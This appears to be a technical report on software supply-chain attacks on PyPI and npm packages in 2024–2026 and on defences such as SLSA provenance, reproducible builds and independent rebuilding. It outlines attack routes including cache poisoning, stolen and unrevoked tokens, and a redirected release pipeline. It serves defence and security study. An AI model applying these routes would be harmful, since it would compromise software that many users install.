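On 4 December 2024 an attacker sent the Ultralytics repository a pull request, a proposed change that anyone with a GitHub account can submit. One of the project's pipelines unsafely ran text that the attacker had put in the pull request. This let the attacker write to the pipeline's cache, where GitHub keeps downloaded files between runs to save time. According to PyPI's analysis, the release pipeline restored files from the poisoned cache, and these added a cryptocurrency miner to the package during the build.

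Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 both contained the miner and had valid attestations pointing to the Ultralytics repository and its publishing script. Reading the source at the attested commit would not have revealed the attack. A user noticed it by comparing the package on PyPI with the code on GitHub, and reported the difference. Version 8.3.41 stayed online for about twelve hours. The maintainers then published 8.3.42, meant as a clean replacement, but the cache was still poisoned, so they had to withdraw it too.

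On 7 December the attacker uploaded two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, this time with an old API token that the project had not revoked. These versions had no attestations, because PyPI accepts attestations only from the registered pipeline. A user who insisted on attestations would have rejected the second pair but installed the first. Isolating the release build from the cache would have stopped the first pair, and deleting the token would have stopped the second.

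### TanStack, May 2026

Seventeen months later the same route worked on a much larger scale. On 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious files in 42 npm packages from TanStack, which makes libraries for web applications. SLSA describes three steps:

1. A TanStack pipeline that measured the size of proposed changes ran outsiders' code with the repository's own privileges. The attacker submitted a pull request with malicious code, and the pipeline ran it.
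2. That code put false entries into the cache of downloaded packages that the release pipeline would later restore.
3. When the release pipeline ran, the attacker's code read the identity token from the build machine's memory. With it, the attacker published to npm and obtained signing certificates from Fulcio.

The attestations correctly listed a GitHub-hosted machine, the TanStack/router repository and the release script on its main branch. A user who compared these details with those of an earlier release would have found no difference.

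The one visible sign of trouble was that the project's tests caught a problem and both runs that published malicious packages failed. By then the attackers had already used the stolen token to publish them. In SLSA's view, an alert for packages published during failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes. The security company Aikido reported the attack the same day.

The malware spread from TanStack to more than 170 npm packages, including some from the AI company Mistral and the software company UiPath. It also reached two packages on PyPI, including version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the Python library for calling Mistral's models. LiteLLM was not affected because its code sends requests directly to Mistral's servers and never installs that library.

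TanStack has since removed the unsafe trigger, pinned all its actions to commits and required phishing-resistant two-factor authentication. It also checks its pipeline files with zizmor.

### The dispute over Level 3

Several reports said the malicious TanStack packages had valid attestations at SLSA Build Level 3. This would be a serious problem for the specification, since Level 3 is supposed to hold even when an attacker gets code into a build. The SLSA project replied that the attestations were valid but the builds had never met Level 3. npm's provenance reaches only Level 2, which does not require isolation between builds.

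The requirements support SLSA's position, though SLSA has an interest in defending its own specification. Level 3 rules out cache poisoning, access to the platform's signing secrets and one build influencing a later one, and the TanStack attack depended on all three. The reports apparently treated a valid provenance record as proof that the build was isolated.

SLSA also argues that a Level 3 platform would have blocked this attack. That seems right for the route the attackers took, because the malicious code would have stayed in the run that tested the pull request. But the original mistake, running outsiders' code with the repository's privileges, is outside SLSA's scope, and attackers can exploit it without touching a cache. At Trivy, attackers used the same kind of mistake to steal a privileged access token, and an isolated release build would not have prevented the theft.

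The same article acknowledges a more general limit. Once an attacker controls the code inside a trusted build, the platform can accurately record a build that the project never intended. Level 3 does not make a hostile build's output safe or guarantee that the source code and build settings are trustworthy. According to SLSA, no rule about the resulting attestation can fix this.

Checking for the expected builder would not have revealed the weakness either, because TanStack's legitimate releases came from the same builder. The user would have had to know which level that builder reached and refuse those legitimate releases too.

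### LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 2026

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the second attack on LiteLLM in 2026 to a key that the company had leaked in May and never revoked. The attackers did not need a flaw in the build. Jensen is LiteLLM's director of security and Wang is an engineer there.

On 27 May 2026 someone at the company committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool in which AI agents write code and open pull requests. Staff soon noticed, replaced the commit with a force push and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. A force push removes a commit from a branch's history, but GitHub can still serve it to anyone who has the hash. Jensen and Wang's report links to the replaced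 commit.

The platform needed a GitHub token to open pull requests. The company had given it an unrestricted token belonging to the owner of its entire GitHub organisation. GitHub normally asks owners to authenticate again before sensitive changes, but not when someone uses such a token.

On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and copied the token. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the attacker added commits to temporary branches of two repositories late that evening. The commits started pipelines that sent out the secrets they could access, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers. The attacker deleted the records of those runs within minutes.

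LiteLLM publishes from a separate release repository. The attacker first proposed a change there through the normal review process but could not get the approval needed to merge it. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off the repository's protections and pushed the change directly. After that, the pipeline fetched its source from Berri-AI/litellm, a lookalike repository, instead of BerriAI/litellm.

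The attacker still had to start a release and get it approved. Normally an authorised engineer starts a release, and an account that works only from a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release, so that it could publish fixes more often. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and another's to approve it.

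| 21 October 2026, UTC | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides the protections and redirects the pipeline |
| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes the container images |
| 11:53 | The attacker begins deleting the records of the release runs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, of the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the release |
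| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the images from Docker Hub |

LiteLLM 1.107.0 contained a back door for running further code and a program that stole credentials, including the keys for language-model services that a LiteLLM server stores for its users. The malware ran whenever Python started, as the malware in version 1.82.8 had in March. PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, gives about 49,000 downloads, a count by the security company Wiz that includes mirrors and automated builds.

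That is about 480 downloads a minute over 103 minutes, compared with about 780 a minute in March. More users may have had lock files or waiting periods by October, but the two counts come from different organisations, and LiteLLM's normal traffic may have changed in between.

Revoking the master key in May would have stopped this attack, and a token that could only open pull requests would have contained it. The relaxed approval rule probably mattered less because, as Jensen and Wang point out, an owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule. They think the attacker used the engineers' tokens to leave fewer suspicious entries in the audit log.

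### Why the March precautions did not help

After the March attack, LiteLLM moved releases into a dedicated repository, adopted trusted publishing, began signing its container images and made version tags on Docker Hub immutable. These measures protect stored credentials and files already public. In October the attacker controlled the release pipeline, so trusted publishing gave the malicious release a valid short-lived token. The immutable tags did not help because v1.107.0 was a new tag, and labels such as `latest` have to move with each release.

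The company wrote in its first notice, quoted in LiteLLM's *17 posts tagged with "incident-report"*, that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". According to Jensen and Wang, though, one owner's token could switch off every protection the company had set up on GitHub, which makes the controls look much less independent.

### What an attestation for 1.107.0 would have shown

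LiteLLM wrote that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious release. The company was signing its container images at the time, but it is unclear whether the seven wheels on PyPI had attestations. The standard publishing tool creates them by default (PyPI, 2024), but many of LiteLLM's legitimate releases after March lacked them.

A sister package's attestation suggests what the record would have contained. PyPI's *litellm-dev* page shows a placeholder release from the same company, with a publish attestation that identifies the repository BerriAI/project-releaser, a script in it and a commit. The attestation does not include BerriAI/litellm, where LiteLLM's developers write the software. A publish attestation has no field for a separate source repository, and the example in PyPI's *Producing attestations* leaves the predicate empty.

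An attestation of this kind on 1.107.0 would have named project-releaser, as one on a legitimate release would, and not the lookalike repository. The commit hash would have pointed to the attacker's change or a later commit, but outsiders could not have inspected that commit because project-releaser is private.

The separate release repository was meant to keep publishing credentials away from tools like the scanner that LiteLLM blamed for the March theft, but it also left users with a record that traces a package only to the release pipeline, not to the source code. Full SLSA provenance could close this gap if it listed the source repository among the resolved dependencies. In this attack, it would then have contained "Berri-AI", and a program comparing that with the expected name would have caught the extra hyphen.

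Attestations would also have left evidence that the attacker could not remove. Deleting the run records on GitHub does not delete entries in Rekor, where LiteLLM could have found the time and the commit.

### The package and its public source

Outsiders could tell that the published files did not match the public code. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared every file in the source distribution with the project's Git history. One extra line in the build settings configured the build tool to include a folder of malicious files. The folder was missing from the source distribution, so the line was the only visible trace in it. No public commit in LiteLLM's repository contained the line or the folder.

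The comparison was harder than it should have been because the release did not match its own tag. The v1.107.0 tag pointed to a commit whose settings gave the version as 1.108.0. The source distribution matched a commit made almost two hours later, apart from the malicious addition and a harmless one-line edit in each of four files. LiteLLM's legitimate releases contained the same four edits. An automatic comparison with the tag would therefore have flagged a legitimate release too, and someone would have had to read the differences to find the malicious one.

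### LiteLLM's changes after October

LiteLLM locked its public registries and removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account, which it was confident the attacker had not reached. It also began revoking all tokens for its internal systems, in case the attacker had copied them.

On 23 October the company replaced the key it used to sign container images. Since 15 November, beginning with a development release of version 1.111.0, it has used keyless signing through Sigstore, which leaves no stored key for an attacker to copy. The October images would still have passed verification under keyless signing, because the real pipeline would have signed them with its real identity.

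LiteLLM's *20 posts tagged with "security"* describes two further measures. Trail of Bits has reviewed the code for vulnerabilities in a programme run with OpenAI, and LiteLLM is publishing the fixes in stages. LiteLLM also runs a private registry that gives customers fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities before the public gets them. That registry did not distribute the October malware. The review looked for flaws in LiteLLM's own code, and the October attacker did not need any.

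### Microsoft's agent-framework, November 2026

On 17 November 2026, an attacker published versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 of agent-framework, Microsoft's open-source package for building AI agents, 33 minutes apart. Both contained a credential-stealing program that ran whenever Python started. OpenSourceMalware's *Official Microsoft agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (2026) reports that both versions came from Microsoft's official publisher account, which it says was probably compromised. The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026) says it is unclear how the attacker got publishing access.

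The timing is the strongest evidence that the attacker had continuing access. According to OpenSourceMalware, the attacker published the second version after PyPI had quarantined the first, which would mean that PyPI acted within 33 minutes. PyPI then quarantined the publisher as well.

It is also unclear whether the two releases had attestations. Valid attestations from Microsoft's usual pipeline would point to a takeover like the one at LiteLLM. If earlier releases had attestations and these two did not, a stolen account or token would be more likely.

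OpenSourceMalware warns that lock files would not have protected anyone who resolved either version, but this is true only of lock files written that day.

On build machines, the malware also requested new identity tokens from GitHub and Microsoft's cloud services. Replacing stored passwords afterwards does not revoke these tokens. Trusted publishing relies on the same kind of short-lived token, so a pipeline that installs untrusted packages in a job with permission to publish can let an attacker publish releases of that project too. Installing and publishing in separate jobs avoids this.

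### Which controls would have stopped which attack

In the table, the project and its users already have each control in place. The lock file predates the attack and contains digests, and the waiting period is three days. The signature check accepts any validly signed file from the registry. The identity check also requires the project's usual repository and release script. "Independent rebuild" means somebody rebuilt the package from the public source and compared the result with the released package before users installed it.

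The table includes the March 2026 attacks for comparison. A dash means the control does not apply, as with trivy-action, which pipelines fetch as source code directly from Git. For the packages, a commit pin would have helped only users who built the software themselves from the public repository, so the entry is "No" for everyone who installed from a registry.

| Incident | Commit pin | Lock file | Waiting period | Signature | Identity check | Isolated build | Independent rebuild |
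|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 (poisoned cache) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 (old token) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| trivy-action, March 2026 (moved tags) | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 (stolen token) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| TanStack, May 2026 (poisoned cache) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
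| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 2026 (redirected pipeline) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, after reading the differences |
| agent-framework, November 2026 (cause unknown) | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Only if the public source was clean |

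## Reproducible builds and independent rebuilding

In most of the attacks in the table, the published package differed from what an untampered build of the public source would have produced. Someone else who repeats the build on another machine can find that difference without trusting the project's build machine, even if the signature is valid and the provenance record is accurate. But two untampered builds often differ too, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove an attack.

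A build is reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate the artifact bit for bit (Levsen, 2026, *reproduce.debian.net*). To check such a build, a rebuilder only has to compare the digests of the original and rebuilt artifacts. If they match, an attacker who tampered with the original build machine would also have had to tamper with the rebuilder's in the same way. If they differ, the cause may be tampering or a different build environment, and someone has to find out which.

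### Why honest builds differ

Levsen lists timestamps as the most common cause of differences between builds, followed by build paths and then everything else. A small invented package, tinyvocab 1.0, illustrates how these differences arise. It is pure Python, and its maintainer uses a simple build tool that takes no precautions against them. The maintainer builds the wheel on 1 June 2026, and a rebuilder builds the same commit a week later.

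| Part of the wheel | Published | Rebuilt | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time stored with each file | 1 June, 12:00 | 8 June, 09:30 | The clock | Use the commit's time for every file |
| Order of the files in the archive | `vocab.py` first | `__init__.py` first | The order in which the disk lists them | Sort the names |
| A line in a generated file | `/home/runner/work` | `/tmp/build` | The directory of the build | Leave the path out, or build in the same directory |
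| "Generator" line in the WHEEL file | buildtool 2.1 | buildtool 2.3 | The tool's version | Pin the exact version |
| Digests in RECORD | | | The two changed files above | Disappears with the other fixes |

Every line of the package's own code is the same in both wheels, but their digests have nothing in common.

The usual fix for timestamps is an environment variable, `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, which holds a time in seconds since the start of 1970. Build tools that support it use this value instead of the clock. If the maintainer and the rebuilder both set it to 1780315200, every file in both wheels gets the time 12:00 UTC on 1 June 2026. The rebuilder needs the maintainer's value and can often read it from the published wheel.

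Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that works on this problem across many distributions, maintains tools for tracking down the remaining differences. Diffoscope unpacks two artifacts and shows where they differ. Disorderfs is a file system that deliberately behaves inconsistently, for example by listing files in a changing order, to expose hidden dependencies on that order.

### Thompson's compiler and diverse double-compiling

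Pinning the compiler makes builds match, but it does not help if the compiler itself is malicious. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described a compiler that adds a back door whenever it compiles the system's login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice the code that does this, so he added a second piece of code that inserts both pieces again whenever the compiler compiles its own source. He could then delete both from the source, and every later version built with that compiler would still contain them. If all rebuilders used this compiler, their login programs would match and contain the same back door.

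David A. Wheeler's countermeasure, diverse double-compiling, uses an unrelated compiler. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler, $s$ its source code and $T$ the unrelated compiler, and let $X(s)$ be the program that compiler $X$ makes from $s$.

1. Compile the source with the unrelated compiler to get $B = T(s)$. Its machine code will look different from $A$'s, but it should behave the same, because both come from $s$.
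2. Compile the source again with the result to get $C = B(s)$.
3. Compare $C$ with $A$ bit for bit.

If $A$ contains no hidden code and its developers built it with itself, then $A = A(s)$. Since $A$ and $B$ behave alike, they must produce the same output from the same input, so $C$ equals $A$. If $A$ contains hidden code, $C$ will lack it and differ from $A$, unless $T$ contains the same code. The method works only if the compiler's build is reproducible.

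Pure-Python packages need no compiler, but they still depend on a build tool. Cannon (2026) warns in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* that a compromised build tool could insert malicious code into a wheel whose source is clean.

### The xz backdoor

A rebuilder can also start from the wrong source. On 29 March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, reported a back door in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of XZ Utils, a compression library that most Linux distributions include. He had noticed that remote logins took about half a second longer than usual. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for more than two years and become a co-maintainer.

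The malicious machine code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The script that activated it during a build was only in the source archives that the maintainer uploaded with each release, and distributions normally build from those archives. Archives for projects of this kind usually contain generated scripts that aren't in the repository, so an unfamiliar one did not stand out.

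Rebuilding from the release archive would have reproduced the back door exactly, while rebuilding from the Git repository would have produced a clean library that did not match the distributed one. What a rebuild can detect therefore depends on whether it starts from the repository that people review or from an archive that the maintainer prepared.

The same gap exists on PyPI between source distributions and repositories. In July 2026, according to Reproducible Builds, Li, Jiang and colleagues published VCAligner, a tool that finds the commit behind a source distribution by comparing file contents instead of relying on the version tag. In a test on 2,984 popular packages, tags appeared to work for 85%, but reviewers would have had to examine more than 10.3 million commits for the other 15%. Matching by content reduced that to under 65,000.

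### Debian's results

Debian has the longest record of measuring reproducibility. Its continuous tests build each package twice under deliberately different conditions. In bookworm, the 2023 release, 33,222 packages (96.9%) were identical across both builds on amd64, the architecture of ordinary Intel and AMD computers, according to Reproducible Builds. Another 697 (2.0%) differed and 256 (0.7%) failed to build. Trixie, the 2025 release, also reached 96.9%.

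This is a stress test, and it does not involve the files that Debian's users install. Since late 2024, a separate service, reproduce.debian.net, has rebuilt the distributed packages and compared the results with them. Levsen's figures from May 2026 are similar overall but less even:

| Debian packages for amd64 | Identical to the distributed file |
|---|---|
| Forky (the next release) | 97.2% |
| Trixie | 95.6% |
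| Trixie security updates | 82.7% |

The low figure for security updates comes from a small group, in which only 15 source packages failed.

The rebuilds work because Debian keeps the information they need. Debian builds the packages on its own machines and records the exact version of every package in the build environment in a `.buildinfo` file for each build. The rebuilding program, rebuilderd, fetches the same versions from an archive of old packages and repeats the build. Debian also stores the source package, so nobody has to search for the right commit. On PyPI, by contrast, each project chooses where and how to build and uploads only the result.

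Debian has also worked on reproducibility for years, and Levsen counts 4,347 related bugs fixed. On 9 May 2026, according to *bits from the release team* (Gevers, 2026), Debian began blocking unreproducible new packages, and existing packages that stop being reproducible, from entering its testing branch. Existing packages that were already unreproducible may stay for now, and the release team can grant exceptions.

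Even a central archive does not keep software rebuildable forever. F-Droid, a distributor of open-source Android apps, rebuilds each app when it publishes it. According to the July report from Reproducible Builds, Nanni, Malka and colleagues later tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had already confirmed as reproducible, some of them from 2018. They could rebuild 83%, and 94% of those still matched, so about 78% of the original set was still reproducible. Most failures came from dependencies that had disappeared. A rebuild is therefore easiest soon after release, which is also when it is most useful against an attack.

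### Rebuilding popular PyPI packages

*No Snake Oil* measures how far PyPI is from Debian's results. Dietrich, White and their co-authors took 2,500 packages that the index libraries.io ranks highly and collected up to five recent releases of each, for a total of 12,180 after removing duplicates. They excluded 1,731 releases that contain compiled code, because neither of their rebuilding tools handles it. The remaining 10,449 pure-Python releases should be easier to reproduce, because they don't involve compilers or processor differences.

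The researchers ran Oracle's macaron and Google's oss-rebuild on every release. Two of the four authors work at Oracle. Each tool had to find the source repository and commit, work out the build instructions and produce a wheel. The experiment took about 24 days on one computer.

| Result | Macaron | oss-rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Releases attempted | 10,449 | 10,449 |
| Tool produced a wheel | 7,106 (68.0%) | 5,908 (56.5%) |
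| Wheel identical to the published one | 1,092 (15.4% of rebuilds) | 1,131 (19.1% of rebuilds) |
| Source matches the published wheel | 5,960 (83.9% of rebuilds) | 5,541 (93.8% of rebuilds) |
| Wheel equivalent after normalisation | 3,588 (60.2% of those with matching source) | 4,374 (78.9% of those with matching source) |

Macaron produced identical wheels for 10.5% of all attempted releases, and oss-rebuild did so for 10.8%. Macaron's 15.4% match rate is slightly too low because it includes 470 rebuilds that had no published wheel to compare with. Excluding them gives 16.5%.

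For the source comparison, the researchers took each Python file in the published wheel, looked for its counterpart in the commit the tool had chosen, and compared the two after removing comments and formatting. A release failed if any file was unmatched or different. A failure does not prove that the tool chose the wrong commit, because many projects generate or rewrite files during the build.

The reasons for failed rebuilds differ between the tools:

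| Where the rebuild stopped | Macaron | oss-rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the published wheel | Not applicable | 1,316 (29.0%) |
| Finding the repository and commit | 1,401 (41.9%) | 1,115 (24.6%) |
| Working out the build instructions | 292 (8.7%) | 273 (6.0%) |
| Installing build tools and dependencies | 926 (27.7%) | 542 (11.9%) |
| Running the build | 666 (19.9%) | 156 (3.4%) |
| Producing the expected wheel | 53 (1.6%) | 1,061 (23.4%) |
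| Unclear | 5 (0.1%) | 78 (1.7%) |

Macaron's largest problem is that it often cannot find a package's repository. Some of oss-rebuild's failures come from its own limitations. In 343 cases it looked for a folder under a slightly different spelling of the package name, such as "Pygments" instead of "pygments". Both tools also failed on LiteLLM releases. oss-rebuild did not support the build tool used by version 1.83.13, and macaron lacked the exact version of the build tool that 1.84.0rc1 required.

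### Accepting wheels that are equivalent but not identical

If a security team investigated every wheel that differed from its rebuild, it would have to look at more than four out of five, nearly all of them harmless. Dietrich and White expect that engineers would soon ignore the alarms. Their tool, daleq4py, therefore removes harmless differences before comparing. This process is called normalisation, and two wheels count as equivalent if they are the same afterwards:

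$W_1 \simeq W_2 \iff \mathrm{norm}(W_1) = \mathrm{norm}(W_2)$

The tool first turns each wheel into a list of facts, made up of its metadata entries and a digest of each file. For Python files, it also computes a digest of the code without comments or formatting. It then applies written rules that remove or rewrite facts, and compares what remains. It records which rule produced each remaining fact so that a person can check the decision.

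The WHEEL file of absl-py 2.2.1, a Google utility library, names setuptools 75.6.0 as the build tool. Rebuilding with another version would change this line and the WHEEL file's digest in RECORD. One of the comparison tool's rules drops the line if it names a well-known build tool. Another drops the entries from RECORD, which the comparison tool does not need because it has computed the digests itself. Other rules allow for differences in line endings, the location of licence files, the metadata format version and the way a dependency is written.

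This also helps with Thompson's problem. A rebuilder can confirm the wheel using a different build tool from the maintainer's, so the result no longer depends on trusting one tool.

A rule that removes too much could hide a malicious change. Dietrich and White argue that their rules remove only information that does not affect behaviour, but they checked this by reading the rules, not by machine proof. An added file, like the one that made LiteLLM 1.82.8 run malicious code whenever Python started, would leave a digest that the published rules do not remove, so the wheels would not match. Ignoring comments is less certain to be safe, because some programs read source code as text. TorchScript, an older compiler for PyTorch, accepts argument types written in comments, so in principle a changed comment could change its output.

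Normalisation also works only if the differences lie in packaging. Liu and Tsai (2026) found in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the differing bytes in compressed model files are the model's numbers.

### Reproducible but not verifiable

Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reproducibility is Not Enough* that the debate has focused on the wrong obstacle. Even if a build is deterministic, an outsider can reproduce it only by finding out which commit, tools and commands the maintainer used. They call an artifact verifiable if an independent party can start from the published file and recover enough of this information to produce an equivalent copy.

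They built a pipeline that uses only information from the registry, the linked repository and any provenance, with no human help. They ran it on the latest release of 34,005 packages from four registries, and accepted three levels of match:

- The two files are identical.
- The archives contain identical files but differ in packing, such as timestamps or order.
- The remaining differences are all on a fixed list of metadata files and fields.

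To test determinism alone, they ran each rebuild twice in the same environment, and between 93% and 100% of the pairs were identical, depending on the registry. That is close to Debian's 96.9%, although Debian's test is harder because it varies the conditions. Matching the published file was much less common. For packages without provenance, the results were:

| Registry | Rebuild completed | Match among completed rebuilds | Match among all attempts |
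|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |
| PyPI (Python) | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |

The last column is the product of the other two. crates.io does best partly because its packages normally include the commit hash. The sample omits packages with no public repository, which make up between 14.7% and 42.4% of a registry, so the true shares are probably lower, though a better pipeline could raise them.

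On PyPI, packages with attestations were rebuilt successfully about 40 percentage points more often than packages without them, even when the rebuild pipeline ignored the attestations. Using the commit recorded in the attestation added only 3.6 points. Projects that publish attestations apparently also have tidier builds, and an attestation leaves out most of what a rebuilder needs besides the commit.

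Solarin and colleagues examined 134 artifacts that had provenance but did not exactly match their rebuilds, and identified 185 causes. Most were different versions of build tools or dependencies (47), changes the release pipeline made to the source (38), or files the pipeline generated (28). Timestamps accounted for only 18. In one case the maintainer used version 3.2.3 of Cython, a tool that translates Python-like code into C, while the rebuild fetched 3.2.6 and got different C files. An AI coding agent did much of the classification. It tested each suspected cause by correcting it and checking whether the match improved, which can show that something contributed but not that it was the only cause.

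Rerunning projects' original release scripts improved the result for five of 210 packages in a trial. The scripts were fragile outside their usual environment, and about nine in ten failed even for packages that were otherwise easy to reproduce. Only one package went from not matching to matching exactly, because its script pinned a build tool whose version the pipeline had guessed wrong. Solarin and colleagues conclude that build machines should record tool versions and source changes during the build and attach the record to the artifact.

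The most permissive level of match used by Solarin and colleagues tolerates differences in Python's METADATA file, which names a package's dependencies, and in generated `_version.py` files, which contain code. If a comparison skipped such a file completely, an attacker could use it to add a malicious dependency or malicious code. Daleq4py is stricter here because it keeps the dependencies and standardises only how they are written. Solarin and colleagues acknowledge that their list of tolerated differences may be too permissive, and they treat a match at this level as evidence that the artifact corresponds to its source, not as proof that every difference is harmless.

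### OSS Rebuild as a service

Google runs its rebuilding tool, OSS Rebuild, as a public service so that users do not have to rebuild packages themselves. *Introducing OSS Rebuild* (Suozzo, 2025) announced it in July 2025 for PyPI, npm and crates.io. The service works out build instructions automatically, rebuilds the package in Google's environment, normalises the rebuilt and published copies, and compares them. If they match, it publishes signed SLSA provenance at Build Level 3. The package's maintainers do not have to take part or give consent.

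A user can fetch the record for a release with a single command:

```
oss-rebuild get pypi absl-py 2.0.0
```

The record includes the build instructions as a Dockerfile, a recipe for a container, so the user can repeat Google's rebuild instead of relying on it. In a 2026 talk, Suozzo said the service also covered RubyGems and Debian.

Coverage is the main limitation. Solarin and colleagues ran Google's oss-rebuild and their own pipeline on 600 popular packages, half of which oss-rebuild already covered. Oss-rebuild verified 158 (26%) and their pipeline 331 (55%). Oss-rebuild did better only on the npm packages it already covered (46% against 39%), because people maintain some of its build instructions by hand. It verified none of the crates.io packages outside its coverage. The comparison favours the researchers' own tool, and they note that they may have missed options that would have improved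 oss-rebuild's results.

Because so many rebuilds fail, a missing record is weak evidence of an attack. The service produces no record for a package that contains code missing from the public repository, but it also produces none if the build fails or nobody has tried it. As with attestations, a missing record is suspicious mainly when the package's earlier releases all have one. The rebuild starts only after the release is public, so it protects people who wait a few days before installing but not those who install within the first hour.

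Users of the service also trust Google's machines and matching rules in place of the project's. Several independent rebuilders would reduce that dependence. Levsen, who helps run the Debian rebuilds, asked his audience, "do you really want to put all your trust in me", and invited others to set up their own rebuilders. Five or six instances were checking Debian at the time, and comparing their results through transparency logs was planned but not yet in place.

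Cannon, a Python core developer, would like PyPI to collect such results. Companies that already rebuild packages for their own use could report successful rebuilds, and PyPI would show that a named party had independently reproduced the file. Installers could then prefer those files. For this to work widely, packages would have to record where their source came from and which tools built them. Wheels can already list the tools in their folder for bills of materials, and build tools could fill in the list automatically, but source distributions have nowhere to put it. Even if a rebuild did not match exactly, users could check the list for a build tool later found to be compromised. Cannon wants the label to remain a bonus, with no penalty for projects that cannot earn it.

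## Compiled and scientific software

PyTorch, NumPy and the other packages that do most of the numerical work in machine learning consist largely of compiled code. To rebuild one of them exactly, an outsider needs the same compiler and libraries that the maintainers used, and some of PyTorch's libraries come from NVIDIA and Intel without source code. Dietrich and White excluded such packages, which accounted for 1,731 of 12,180 releases, from their rebuilding study.

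### What a PyTorch wheel contains

PyTorch 2.15.0 has 28 wheels on PyPI, totaling 9.0 GB, one for each combination of seven Python builds and four platforms. PyPI gives a SHA-256 digest for every wheel, so a lock file can pin each one. The release has no source distribution. It also has no attestations, and the project did not use trusted publishing, so users have no signed evidence that PyTorch's own pipeline made the files. NumPy 2.5.5, from November 2026, has both a source distribution and attestations.

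The PyTorch wheel for Linux on Intel and AMD processors is about 539 MB. An outsider can trace some of its parts much further than others:

| Part | Public source | Build recipe | Digest of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python files | Yes | Mostly copied as they are | Yes, in RECORD |
| PyTorch's C++ and GPU code | Yes | Yes, but NVIDIA's GPU compiler is closed | Yes, for each compiled library |
| oneDNN, Intel's neural-network library | Yes | Yes | No, part of PyTorch's libraries |
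| MAGMA, for linear algebra on GPUs | Yes, with PyTorch's patches | Yes | No, part of PyTorch's libraries |
| MKL, Intel's maths library | No | No | No, part of PyTorch's libraries |

The wheel lists exact versions of NVIDIA's CUDA libraries as dependencies, and pip downloads them as separate wheels. A lock file can pin those wheels too, but most have no public source, so only NVIDIA can rebuild them.

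Even a complete set of digests does not cover all the code that runs. Some packages ship GPU code in PTX, an intermediate language that the NVIDIA driver translates into machine code for the user's GPU. The wheels contain neither the driver, which is installed on the user's computer, nor the final machine code.

### Variants by GPU, processor and maths library

According to the documentation site pypackaging-native, wheels for compiled GPU libraries are so large mainly because they have to support several generations of GPU. PyTorch therefore offers only one CUDA version on PyPI and keeps builds for other versions on its own index. Users have to know which version their computer needs and give pip the address of the right index.

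*PEP 817*, a proposal for Python packaging, would let the installer detect the GPU and choose the build. *PEP 825* (Dekhtiar, Górny and colleagues, 2026) defines the file format for this, and the Python community has provisionally accepted it. Each wheel may carry a label such as `x86_64_v3_openblas`, which stands for a processor level and a maths library. The installer ranks the compatible variants and installs the highest-ranked one.

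This would make installation easier, but the same command could then install different files on two computers. Users comparing their installations would have to compare the digests of the same variant. Maintainers would also have more files to build and sign, and rebuilders would have more to check.

### Libraries copied into wheels

Many compiled wheels also contain libraries from other projects. The Python package igraph, for example, uses libxml2, a library for reading XML files. The igraph build pipeline installs Red Hat's libxml2 package in a container. The tool auditwheel then copies the library into the wheel, so igraph works on Linux systems that lack it. Someone who installs this wheel on Debian gets Red Hat's copy of libxml2, and Debian's security updates don't replace it.

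Few packages bundle libraries, but many depend on one that does. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (*Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications*, 2026) found bundled libraries in 1,878 of the 100,000 most popular PyPI packages. Through dependencies, these libraries affect 28% of PyPI. Larson (*Unmasking Phantom Dependencies with Software Bill-of-Materials as Ecosystem-Neutral Metadata*, 2025) counted 212 packages among the top 5,000 that use auditwheel to bundle libraries. Only six include OpenBLAS, a linear algebra library, but those six have about 600 million downloads a month.

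A version number is not enough to tell whether a bundled library has a known flaw. Linux distributions often fix flaws in an old version without changing its main version number, so a scanner that relies on it raises false alarms. Alexopoulos and colleagues traced the libraries to their origin. Auditwheel changes a library's header but not its code, so they hashed the code and looked up the hash in a database of old Linux packages. If there was no match, they assumed the maintainer had compiled the library from source, and got the version by calling the library's own functions.

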